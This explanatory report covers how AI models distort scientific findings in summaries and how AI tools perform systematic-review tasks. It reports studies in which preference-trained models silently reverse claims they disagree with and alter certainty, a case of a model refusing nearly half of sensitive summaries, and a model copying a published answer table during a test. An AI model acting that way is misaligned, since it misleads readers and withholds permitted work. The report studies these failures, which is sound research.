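Top medical journals usually report results in the past tense, and only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion, compared with 88 of the 100 from multidisciplinary journals. People often report findings in the present tense, so a chatbot that simply writes ordinary English will look careless next to the medical abstracts. The newer models were tested only on medical texts. The headline of Utrecht University's announcement of the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, would itself count as a generalized conclusion, as would the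 title of Grawitch's newsletter post about the study, *AI Overgeneralizes Science*.

The breakdown does contain evidence of broadening beyond changes in tense. With the simple request, GPT-4 Turbo turned a more specific claim into a generic one in 51 of 200 summaries and did the reverse in 17. For Claude 2, the counts were 13 and 12. Recommendations were a minor problem, as all four older models removed them slightly more often than they added them.

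### Summaries of texts that already overstate

The experiment compares summaries with the authors' wording, and authors often overgeneralize too. More than half of the 200 abstracts already contained a generalized conclusion. A summary that copies an overly broad claim therefore counts as faithful.

Abstracts may be a particularly poor basis for summaries. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an OpenAI model rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different parts of 14,149 articles from eight journals. In six of the journals, the discussion section stated it least strongly. The ratings come from one model and the journals from one publisher. But if the pattern is general, a tool that can't get past a paywall and summarises the abstract will present findings more confidently than the authors do in the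 full paper.

Some abstracts contain spin, which is wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. In one sample of trials whose main result wasn't statistically significant, about 60% of the abstracts had it. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested 22 models from 2023 and 2024 on 30 such abstracts from cancer trials. An earlier team had rewritten each one without spin, changing "at least as effective as", for example, to "not more effective than". The models rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised their ratings by 3.38 points on average, compared with 0.71 points for clinicians and researchers who rated the same abstracts.

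The spin carried over into summaries for the public. Yun and colleagues had the models rewrite every abstract for a ten-year-old, and three of the models rated the summaries. They rated treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points more beneficial in summaries of the spun abstracts than in summaries of the versions without spin. No people rated these summaries, and the test can't show whether the models added spin of their own. On 150 abstracts from other specialties, the differences were only 0.8 to 1.7 points, possibly because a model rather than a person had written the versions without spin.

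### Lost hedges in newer models

The newest models in the Peters and Chin-Yee experiment date from early 2025. The tests of 2026 models measure related failures but don't repeat the experiment's coding, so they can't show directly whether the tendency it measured has grown or shrunk.

The closest study to this question is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measures how certainty changes when models rewrite sentences. Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 sentences stating scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Another model judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. In one example, a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone, and Qwen3, a small open model, rewrote the sentence so that lung disease was the cause.

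The models changed the certainty of a scientific finding in 37.5% to 64% of cases when they paraphrased it, and in 44% to 75% when they rewrote it for a newspaper. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Human-written news articles about the same findings changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases, although the journalists were not following the same instructions.

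Certainty is hard to judge, and the 129 people who checked a sample of the pairs agreed only weakly with one another. The judging model matched their average opinion better than a typical person did.

Larger models did not solve the problem, and they differed in direction. These are the results for rewriting findings as news:

| Model | Made more certain | Made less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |
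| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |

GPT-5.4's fault was therefore understating findings, whereas researchers usually worry about exaggeration. A summary that weakens a well-supported finding also misinforms its reader, and a test that counts only exaggeration would miss that error.

The tasks on whole abstracts, which included summarising, are closer to a research assistant's work. On 500 abstracts, the original five models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that could be matched to the source, raising it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues haven't checked this version of the measure against human judgement.

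Repeated paraphrasing can raise certainty further. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. There was no such build-up for scientific findings, because most of the change happened in the first paraphrase. An assistant that summarises its own notes, and then summarises the summary, could likewise overstate certainty in clinical text.

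AI clinical summaries also drop doctors' hedges. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tests whether models preserve diagnostic uncertainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 left out nearly half of the items it should have kept, and preserved the original uncertainty in only 43% of those it included.

Newer models also overstate conclusions drawn from several sources, as Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*.

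### Why models broaden claims

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that models overgeneralize because of preference training, in which companies adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers. If raters like answers that sound confident and widely applicable, the model will learn to write them. Their experiment supports this only slightly. ChatGPT-4.5, a research preview whose development they take to have been unfinished, overgeneralized less than ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 or DeepSeek, but that is one model, and the difference could have many other causes. Anthropic also uses preference training, yet its Claude models stayed closest to the source.

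A better test compares the same model before and after preference training. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, using summaries of 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the model would accept and the other made a claim it would reject. Before preference training, the open model Tulu 3 70B was 4.2 percentage points less faithful to the claims it would reject. Afterwards the gap was 31.2 points. On documents about sensitive subjects such as health misinformation, the share of its summaries that reversed the claim without telling the reader rose from 6% to nearly half.

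So preference training can make summaries less faithful, but this is a different failure from broadening a claim. The gap in faithfulness almost vanished on subjects where the models had no firm belief, including questions at the frontier of science. Belem and colleagues also found no meaningful relationship between models' prior beliefs about a finding and how they changed its certainty. A model's disagreement with a source is therefore unlikely to explain why it drops the dose and follow-up from a new trial.

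Models may also drop caution because of what the user seems to want. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, showed four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, statistics that couldn't establish cause and effect. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, 92% to 100% of the answers pointed this out. When it asked for practical advice, 7% to 18% did. The models could evidently recognise the limitation, so inability doesn't explain why they left it out of the advice. The study didn't test summaries, but a doctor who asks an assistant what a trial means for a patient is also asking for advice.

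Chin-Yee's other explanation, in the Utrecht University announcement, is that models pick up overgeneralization from scientific writing, where researchers extend results from Western samples to everyone. Peters replied that many of the original articles made no such broad claims, but their summaries did. That rules out simple copying, but a model could still have learned to overgeneralize from the millions of other texts in its training data.

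Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) offer only a partial test of this question in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, because their models wrote from memory, with no source to summarise. They compared seven models that had extra training on scientific papers with the general models they were built from, and had each write paragraphs about 2,500 scientific concepts. Overall, the scientific models wrote only slightly more assertively (4.87 against 4.84 on a six-point scale), although their own probabilities showed less confidence in the words they chose. In two of the seven pairs, the general model was more assertive.

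The news rewrites fit the idea of learned habits better. Claude and Gemini models used phrases typical of science journalism, such as "Scientists have discovered", and dropped the hedges in the process. Belem and colleagues suggest that models learn how each kind of text usually sounds and write that way regardless of the source's content. But the rewrites changed certainty far more often than real news articles did, so imitating journalists can't fully explain the changes.

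Finally, models may misread the generics in their sources. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and two leading models interpret generics. It suggests that models write overly broad summaries because they read a generic more broadly than its author meant. The evidence concerns how models interpret generics, so this explanation of their summaries remains a hypothesis.

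### Do the remedies work?

In the Peters and Chin-Yee experiment, telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion, although the confidence interval ran from 1.11 to 3.26. DeepSeek's count of such conclusions rose from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to people who try not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop, but they didn't test this explanation. Asking the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

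More specific instructions work better. Belem and colleagues told their five models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. Together, these instructions cut the share of news rewrites with altered certainty from 64% to 42%. The last instruction also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. This removes the bias on average, but a reader of a single summary still has roughly a 40% chance of getting the wrong level of certainty. In *Possible or Definite?*, a more guarded prompt raised the share of diagnostic uncertainty preserved by Claude Haiku 4.5 from 43% to 63%.

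Researchers disagree about temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to 0 for important work, because the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 increased changes in certainty in every model they tested, by 9% to 20%, and that most of the changes were toward more confidence. Both results could be right, since Peters and Chin-Yee mainly tracked verb tense, while Belem and colleagues tracked certainty. There is little basis for recommending either setting until someone measures both in the same summaries. Many chat websites don't let users change the temperature.

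Asking a model to look for spin first can reduce its effect. When Yun and colleagues asked models to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment, the effect of spin on their ratings fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. Recognising spin doesn't always prevent it from affecting a model's ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified spin correctly 97% of the time, yet spin affected its ratings more than those of the human experts. The method helped less on the 150 abstracts from other specialties, and Yun and colleagues didn't test whether it improves the summaries themselves. Okumura got a similar benefit by asking models to reconsider their advice in terms of cause and effect, after which 71% to 100% of the answers regained the missing caution.

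Access to the full text may matter as much as the prompt. Singha Roy and colleagues found that, in reports on several sources, instructing models to match each claim to its evidence and giving them the complete documents together more than halved the share of clearly overstated claims. Neither change alone reduced the share as much.

Advice on which model to use goes out of date quickly. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude or older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the 2026 news test, however, Claude Opus 4.7 raised certainty about twice as often as GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap of any model that Zahraei and colleagues tested with a plain summary request. On sensitive documents, though, it refused to write a summary in 46.6% of cases and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%.

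Peters and Chin-Yee also propose that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. This would almost certainly improve a model's score on their measure, but it might not restore any of the missing limits. For example, "Dulaglutide was an effective and safe treatment option for young people with type 2 diabetes" is in the past tense but still omits the dose, the placebo comparison and the 26-week time frame.

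Belem and colleagues suggest having a second program compare each rewrite with its source and reject any that change the certainty, but they haven't tested this. The check could also cover population, dose, comparator and follow-up, and it would then reject the dulaglutide summary in either tense.

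## How well do AI systems carry out the steps of a systematic review?

After the search, a review team screens the records it found, extracts data from the studies it keeps, and assesses their risk of bias. Mistakes at these steps can leave a group of people out of a review or misstate what happened to them. Human reviewers make these mistakes too, so many evaluations compare an AI system with both human reviewers and a reference standard, the set of answers the evaluators treat as correct.

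The most ambitious evaluation is of otto-SR, a system built by a team under Christian Cao of the University of Toronto. Cao and colleagues first described it in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), a preprint they have since revised. According to the project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, users upload the records from a database search. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then converts the papers into structured text, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screens them, and OpenAI's o3-mini extracts the data. These models date from early 2025 and are several generations old. Because users supply the records, otto-SR's scores don't reflect the search failures that limit AI research assistants.

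### Screening

An AI screener applies a review's inclusion criteria to one record at a time and decides whether to keep it. It usually screens titles and abstracts first, then the full text of the records it kept. Evaluators measure its sensitivity (the share of eligible studies it keeps) and its specificity (the share of ineligible records it rejects). Sensitivity matters more because a person can discard an irrelevant paper later, but nobody normally looks again at a rejected one.

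Cao and colleagues tested otto-SR on 32,357 records from five completed reviews. It kept 96.7% of the eligible studies, while graduate-level researchers using the traditional method, in which two people screen each record, kept 81.7%. Specificity was almost the same, at 97.9% for otto-SR and 98.1% for the researchers.

If each eligible study independently had a 96.7% chance of being kept, a review with 20 such studies would keep all of them only about half the time. At the human rate, it would do so about 2% of the time.

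Missing one study can leave a review with no evidence on an entire population. Suppose only one of 20 eligible studies enrolled pregnant women. A screener that rejects only that study has a sensitivity of 95%, but the review loses its only evidence on pregnancy. Screeners may also be more likely to reject such studies, because their abstracts describe patients who look unlike those in the inclusion criteria.

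Wrongly excluding a study can also hide a disagreement between studies. If a screener had rejected the Dhaka trial of the cholera vaccine Shanchol, Cochrane's estimate of the vaccine's protection would have risen from 64% to 76%, and the reviewers would have had no inconsistency to explain. A screener that made only this mistake in a batch of reviews with 64 eligible studies in total would still have a sensitivity of 98%.

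Results also vary from review to review. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (2026) tested three models on five reviews. When screening titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept between 90% and 100% of the eligible studies, depending on the review. Qwen 2.5 saved the most work but kept only 77% to 89% of them.

*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, a two-year blinded evaluation of AI systems working under expert oversight, covered 20,594 titles and abstracts and 2,066 full texts. Sensitivity was 89% to 98% for titles and abstracts and at least 99% for full texts. The evaluators had tuned the systems to keep any doubtful paper, and specificity at the full-text stage was only 6% to 22%. At least 78% of ineligible papers therefore got through that stage, so people still had most of the reading to do.

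### Data extraction

In extraction, the system reads a study report and fills in a list of fields, such as the number of participants, their average age, the dose and the result. Evaluators can measure how many of the required items it found (completeness) and how many of its answers were right (accuracy). Evaluations don't always separate the two.

Cao and colleagues scored 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven reviews. Blinded adjudicators first checked the original reviews' data, so mistakes in those reviews shouldn't have counted against otto-SR. otto-SR's accuracy was 93.1% and the human researchers' was 79.7%. The humans' error rate of 20.3% is a little higher than the 15% that methodologists usually quote for reviewers, but otto-SR's 6.9% is lower than both.

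The two-year programme was larger, with 51,352 data points, and scored completeness and accuracy separately. Median accuracy was 100%, and the lowest was 98%. Median completeness was 92%, with a range of 85% to 98%. Completeness was lower for studies with several subgroups, dense data or non-significant findings.

These omissions are worrying for anyone looking for evidence gaps. If a system omits subgroup results, a group that researchers studied and reported on separately can appear unstudied. If it omits non-significant results, the remaining ones will tend to make treatments look better than they are. Evaluators who score only the values a system returns will miss both problems, because every number in the table can be right while the row for older patients is missing.

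Few evaluations measure how well AI systems extract participant characteristics and study conditions specifically. In the closest one, *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, Sollini, Pini and colleagues (2026) gave several chatbots the 18 papers from their own review of a radioactive treatment for advanced prostate cancer. The chatbots had to fill in 11 entries per paper, including the study design, the patients' baseline characteristics, the drug, the follow-up and the main results.

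In April 2025, DeepSeek R1 filled in 93% of the 198 entries (11 for each of 18 papers) correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 82%, Mistral's Le Chat 79% and ChatGPT 50%. Even DeepSeek and Gemini each got every entry right for only seven papers. These scores combine all 11 entries, so they don't show whether a model was better at copying results or describing patients.

The type of data also matters. Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, found that their system could help a human reviewer with text items but couldn't yet replace people for numbers. Its average accuracy on one set of studies rose from 84.4% to 96.3% after they changed the extraction method but kept the same prompting technique. This is mildly encouraging for descriptions of patients and settings, which are mostly text, but less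 so for counts of women or people over 75 in each trial arm, which are usually in a table.

### Risk-of-bias appraisal

Reviewers assess the risk of bias in randomised trials with a tool called RoB 2, which covers five possible sources: the randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, the measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. For each one, the reviewer answers a set of signalling questions, and a fixed algorithm converts the answers into a judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk. An AI system can answer the questions, make the judgement itself, or do both.

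*Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 40 trials, using a prompt refined on six others. Claude took 1.9 minutes per trial, compared with 31.5 for a person. Its overall judgement matched the consensus of three trained reviewers in 65% of the 20 trials appraised for the effect of being assigned to a treatment, and in 70% of the 20 appraised for the effect of sticking to it.

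These scores are worse than they look. The reviewers had rated all 20 trials in the second group as high risk, so a program that always answered "high risk" would have scored 100%. In the first group they had rated 15 of the 20 as "some concerns", so always giving that answer would have scored 75%.

Claude did better on the signalling questions, matching the reviewers 83% of the time. When the researchers fed those answers into the official RoB 2 algorithm instead of using Claude's own judgements, the overall match rose from 70% to 90% in the second group but stayed at 65% in the first. Some errors came from misreading details. In one case, Claude found the statement that a psychologist had generated the randomisation list with Excel's random-number function, but answered that the paper gave no information on the method. In others, it miscounted the participants who had been randomised or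 had finished the trial, which made its answers about missing data wrong.

Human judgements aren't a firm standard either. The three reviewers and the original Cochrane reviewers agreed on only 67.5% of the trials when judging how outcomes had been measured. They often disagreed about outcomes that patients reported themselves while knowing which treatment they were getting. Some Cochrane reviewers had accepted these outcomes because the staff collecting the reports were blinded.

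The statistic that evaluators choose also affects how good a system looks. Cao and colleagues report agreement of 0.98 for RoB 2, 0.95 for a scale for observational studies and 0.74 for a tool for studies of diagnostic tests. Sollini and colleagues built a custom version of ChatGPT to appraise their 18 papers with another tool, ROBINS-E, and report an agreement of only 0.286. That figure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

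*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

The custom ChatGPT matched the human ratings for 10 of the 18 papers (55.6%). Its kappa was 0.286, which at that level of agreement implies that about 38% was expected by chance. Cao and colleagues reported 0.98 on a different statistic, Gwet's AC2, which is more lenient when most studies get the same rating and can give partial credit for near misses. The two figures therefore differ because of the statistics used as well as the different systems, tools and kinds of study.

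### How closely does a trial resemble ordinary care?

A reader who wants to apply a trial's result also needs to know how similar the trial was to everyday treatment. Raters can use PRECIS-2 to score this from 1 (the trial tests a treatment under ideal conditions) to 5 (it closely matches usual care) in each of nine areas, such as who could join, where the trial took place and how closely staff followed up the patients.

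In *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues (2024) had five models apply PRECIS-2 to 56 trials and two simpler checklists, PRISMA and AMSTAR, to 112 systematic reviews. PRISMA covers how completely a review reports its methods and results, and AMSTAR covers how rigorous the review was. The table shows how often the models' ratings matched the consensus of two human raters.

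| Tool | One human rater | Individual models | Human and model, where they agreed | Items left for a second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | 89–90% | 63–70% | 89–96% | 25–35% |
| AMSTAR | 89% | 53–74% | 91–95% | 27–30% |
| PRECIS-2 | 73–75% | 38–55% | 80–86% | 71–76% |

The models did worst on PRECIS-2. Woelfle and colleagues merged its five-point scale into three categories, so random guessing would have been right about a third of the time. GPT-4 was barely better, at 38%. Pairing a person with a model didn't save much work, since they disagreed on about three-quarters of the items. PRECIS-2 is probably harder because the rater has to know what usual care looks like, and a trial report may not describe it.

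The models in this test came out in 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may well do better at judging whether a trial resembles ordinary care. Neither otto-SR's evaluation nor the two-year programme tested this. Both covered screening and extraction, and otto-SR's evaluation also covered risk of bias.

### Twelve Cochrane reviews, redone

Cao and colleagues used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analyses of all 12 Cochrane reviews in one issue, which involved screening 146,276 records. otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. When they recalculated the meta-analyses, two results became statistically significant and one was no longer significant.

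A small shift in an estimate can change its significance, so three such changes in 12 reviews don't mean that three conclusions were badly wrong. The team was also updating the reviews, so some of the 50 extra studies may have been too recent for the originals to include, rather than overlooked.

otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. The median sounds like a clean record, but the range indicates otherwise. For 12 reviews, standard statistical software gives an upper quartile of 0.25 when nine reviews lost nothing and the other three lost at least one study each. This is still a very good result, and the original authors seem to have missed more. But if the lost studies included the only one on some group, the median would be the same.

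The 50 extra studies also cast doubt on the earlier screening test, which treated the original reviewers' decisions as correct. If published reviews often miss eligible studies, the test would count some of a system's correct inclusions as false positives. The 96.7% sensitivity is based only on the eligible studies that the reviewers had found.

The preprint's claims have become more modest, although the screening and extraction scores haven't changed. In June 2025, Cao and colleagues wrote that language models could "autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance". They reported that otto-SR had redone the 12 reviews in two days, which they equated to about 12 years of human work. They also reported that it had found a median of two extra studies per review. A conference abstract by Cao from May 2026 kept "superhuman" but dropped "autonomously", and gave the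 totals of 114 and 64.

The current version drops both words and the two-day claim and adds the risk-of-bias test. It also explains that two people checked otto-SR's screening and extraction before the meta-analyses, so the changed results came from the AI system and human checkers together.

### Why evaluations disagree

Sollini and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Cao's team. They tested six chatbots on the same prostate cancer review, in February and April 2025. First they asked each one to find and select the studies. The human team had gone through 4,362 records and selected 18 studies. In April, Gemini found 13 of the 18, ChatGPT 9 and Grok 8, while Claude had no access to PubMed and couldn't do the task. In February, an earlier Gemini model had found none and invented 30.

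They also gave the models the 18 papers, along with the human team's tables and figures, and asked for a complete review article. None of the drafts was satisfactory, and most sections were only partly appropriate or worse.

Gemini's 13 out of 18 isn't comparable with otto-SR's 96.7%, because otto-SR received the records from a database search, whereas the chatbots had to search as well as screen. Sollini and colleagues also used one plain prompt per task, to imitate a team without special expertise, while Cao's team built a dedicated workflow with separate models for separate steps. On extraction, where both studies supplied the papers, the best chatbots scored about as well as otto-SR.

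Chance also affects the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet filled in 92% of the entries correctly in February and 82% in April, although the version name was the same. The number of papers it got completely right fell from nine to three. A ten-point difference between two models in a single run may therefore mean very little.

A system may also have had access to the answers. Grok's extraction test failed because Grok found the published review on the web and returned the team's own table. This copying was easy to spot, but it might have gone unnoticed if a model had reproduced parts of the review memorized in training.

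Developers can unintentionally inflate a test score by adjusting a prompt until it does well on a set of studies, then reporting its score on the same set. The usual protection is to lock the test set before working on the prompt. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, looked for this and other safeguards in 229 studies, which contained 440 separate evaluations. Researchers didn't report locking the test set in 439 of the evaluations (99.8%), though some may have done it without saying so.

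The studies averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how completely they reported their methods, with 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for the study protocol. About 65% of the evaluations claimed that the AI system outperformed an alternative, and 47.5% claimed that it was ready for practical use, nearly always with qualifications. Despite this often cautious wording, the studies left out information that others would need to check or repeat the work.

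Who runs the test may also matter. Cao and colleagues evaluated their own system, and outsiders haven't been able to repeat the test. The developers hadn't released the system to the public as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a librarian's page. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, which compares an AI workflow with Cochrane reviews, has authors from the drug company Pfizer and from Elicit. Sollini and colleagues had the opposite interest, since they compared the chatbots with their own work. None of this shows that the results are wrong, but the most and least flattering figures both need an independent check.

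### Cochrane's own trial

Cochrane is testing AI tools for systematic reviews in a study called CESAR. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) set out the protocol in *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*. The study borrows the design of the platform trials that tested covid-19 treatments, in which several treatments share one control group and the organisers can add or drop treatments along the way. In CESAR, AI tools take the place of the treatments, and the control is people doing the work in the conventional way.

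Author teams will try the tools on abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction during roughly 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. For each task, the investigators will compare the conventional approach with an AI system working alone and with one working alongside people. They will also run the fully automated tasks ten times within a day to see whether the answers change. Because the updates are still in progress, a tool can't look up the finished versions, though it could find the previous ones.

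*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a presentation by study leader Gerald Gartlehner, lists the standards a tool must meet to be kept. The standards are based mainly on a survey of what people who produce and use reviews expect. The organisers will drop a tool if its score misses the minimum, or if even the most favourable end of its confidence interval misses the target.

| Measure | Minimum | Target |
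|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in screening | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity in full-text screening | 50% | 60% |
| Sensitivity in data extraction | 90% | 98% |
| Major errors in data extraction | at most 3% | at most 2.5% |

By these standards, the systems in the two-year programme would have failed at full-text screening, where their specificity never exceeded 22%. The human researchers in the otto-SR study, with a sensitivity of 81.7%, would have narrowly met the minimum for screening.

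For the question of gaps, CESAR's most useful feature is that its investigators will not only count errors but also trace how each one affects the meta-analysis and the certainty rating. In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner calls it the first study that sets out to measure this. A missed study that would barely have changed a pooled estimate would then count for less than one whose omission changed the conclusion. Whether a lost subgroup would count depends on whether the review reported that subgroup.

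The sample is small, and Gartlehner describes it as a convenience sample and the analysis as descriptive. An update may add only a few studies, so sensitivity estimates could be very imprecise. CESAR also doesn't cover risk-of-bias appraisal or PRECIS-2 ratings.

Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions, and put five others on a reserve list. It based its choice on information from the developers and doesn't endorse either tool. otto-SR made the shortlist of nine and scored 7 out of 10 for alignment with RAISE, a set of guidelines on responsible AI use in reviews. Nested Knowledge scored 8 and Laser AI 6, but RAISE alignment was only one of the criteria. Gartlehner has declared that RTI International, one of the organisations he works for, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024, and that he has no personal ties to either company.

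Cochrane was aiming for interim analyses in mid-2026 and results later that year, but no accuracy figures appear to be public yet. Meanwhile, Cochrane authors may use AI tools if they can show that doing so won't compromise the review's rigour.

Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of people who produce reviews, health technology assessments or guidelines. Of the 253 who responded, 89% had used an automation tool. Many had later stopped using one, and the main obstacle was not knowing how well the tools worked.

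### Mostly medicine, and mostly screening

Researchers have tested some steps much more than others. *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature* covers 123 articles found in PubMed in November 2022. Of these, 89 dealt with screening records, 13 with data extraction and 9 with risk of bias. The articles date from before most reviewers had access to modern chatbots, so the balance may have changed.

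The evaluations also come mostly from medicine. Biomedical text mining was the most common topic in the survey by Adamidi and colleagues, accounting for ten of the 34 papers. otto-SR's last test used Cochrane reviews, the Sollini comparison was about a cancer treatment, and the two-year programme covered clinical trials and other patient data.

Medicine is probably an easy case because trial reports follow common standards, abstracts often name the population and the comparator, and reviewers have agreed tools such as RoB 2. A study in education or ecology may not describe its sample in the abstract, and there may be no standard checklist for appraising it. An AI screener with 97% sensitivity on drug trials could do much worse in those fields, and tests on medical studies can't show how much worse. CESAR's team includes Max Callaghan, who led the machine-learning map of climate impact studies,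 but it is testing the tools on Cochrane reviews, which are about health.

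## Do AI systems recognise when the evidence is too thin?

After extracting data, a review team has to decide what the studies show, and sometimes the right conclusion is that the evidence is too thin to tell. Testers can check whether a model recognises this by giving it the studies from a finished systematic review and comparing its conclusion with the reviewers'. Because the model doesn't have to search for the studies, a wrong answer comes from how it read or weighed them.

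### MedEvidence

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions that people wrote from the findings of 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The model receives the studies behind the review's finding, as full text where that was openly available and otherwise as abstracts. It explains its reasoning, then picks one of five answers.

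| Correct answer | What the reviewers had concluded |
|---|---|
| Higher, or lower | There is a difference, stated firmly or with a hedge such as "may reduce" |
| No difference | There is "no difference" or "no significant difference" |
| Uncertain effect | They analysed data, but it was too uncertain to judge the effect |
| Insufficient data | No study had enough data on that comparison and outcome |

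The best model, DeepSeek V3, answered 62.4% of questions correctly (95% confidence interval 56.4% to 68.5%), and GPT-4.1 answered 60.4% correctly. DeepSeek V3 scored 32.4% when it was not given the studies, so its higher score did not come only from having memorised the published reviews. Models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they came from, and usually did worse.

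The models did best when the review had found a difference and worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose, often picking "no difference" instead. One question, based on a review, asked whether infections differed when people in schools who had been exposed to covid-19 took daily tests, so that they could keep attending, or isolated for ten days. The one relevant trial gave a ratio of 0.96 for infections with symptoms, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22, and DeepSeek V3 concluded that there was no difference. The reviewers had called the effect uncertain because the interval was wide and many schools had no test results for staff. DeepSeek V3 also overlooked that the evidence was indirect, since the question covered all infections and the trial's figure covered only those with symptoms. None of the 24 models compared on this question got it right.

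Part of the confusion comes from the answer key. When reviewers wrote "no significant difference", Polzak and colleagues recorded "no difference", the error that Altman and Bland warned about in 1995. One question compared closing a small hole in the heart with drug treatment for preventing strokes. Three trials had found no significant benefit from closure in their main analyses (P values of 0.37, 0.34 and 0.08), although in the last of them closure did look better when the investigators counted patients by the treatment they had actually received. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" and was marked wrong. Its answer was arguably better than the key's, because three non-significant trials don't show that two treatments are equally effective.

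### When the studies disagree with the review

Polzak and colleagues also had DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one study at a time, and they counted a study as agreeing with the review if that answer matched the review's. DeepSeek V3 got 92% of questions right when every study agreed with the review and 41% when none did. They take this as a sign that models don't question weak studies the way experts do.

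The method itself accounts for part of the gap, because the same model, DeepSeek V3, produced both measurements. If the model reaches the right answer from each study alone, it will usually reach it from all of them together. Two clinicians repeated the exercise on a sample and agreed with the model's verdicts 74% of the time.

The 41% also mixes two kinds of failure. Some studies disagree with the review because they are weak. For example, two trials had looked at whether starting HIV drugs early raises the risk of an inflammatory reaction linked to a fungal infection. One found no significant difference and the other found a higher risk. A model answered "higher", but the reviewers were uncertain because there were few cases, the diagnosis is rather subjective, and the people making it knew which patients had started early.

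Other studies disagree with the review only because each is too small. Three trials of bystander CPR each found no significant difference in survival between continuous chest compressions and compressions with pauses for rescue breaths, so a model answered "no difference". When pooled, the trials favoured continuous compressions, with a risk ratio of 1.21 and an interval from 1.01 to 1.46. More scepticism would not have helped the model, which needed to do a meta-analysis.

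### Does a better prompt help?

Polzak and colleagues tried a prompt that cast the model as a Cochrane author. The model had to note each study's design, size and patients, grade the evidence, and then answer the question from those notes. The prompt improved the five weakest models but lowered the scores of several of the strongest, including DeepSeek V3, which fell by nearly 20%. Models still did worse with this prompt on questions where the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain.

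The prompt's design may explain some of the fall. Its grading table ranks studies mainly by type, with randomised trials near the top, and doesn't cover missing data. A model that works from its own notes can also lose details that were in the original article. Showing models a few worked examples didn't reliably help. Showing one example raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 56.4% to 61.9% but lowered DeepSeek V3's from 62.4% to 56.7%.

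### How well do people do?

The published version of the MedEvidence study includes a small human comparison. Three clinicians unconnected to the project, with an average of four years' experience, each answered 20 randomly chosen questions using the same texts as the models. They took about ten minutes per question and averaged 71.7%, with individual scores from 65% to 75%.

Polzak and colleagues conclude that no model matched the best clinician. But that clinician answered only 15 of 20 questions correctly, and the 95% confidence interval for that score, about 53% to 89%, includes the best model's result. Clinicians in a hurry probably do somewhat better than these models, and both probably fall far short of matching the reviewers' own conclusions.

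### What MedEvidence leaves out

All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores say little about the models people use now.

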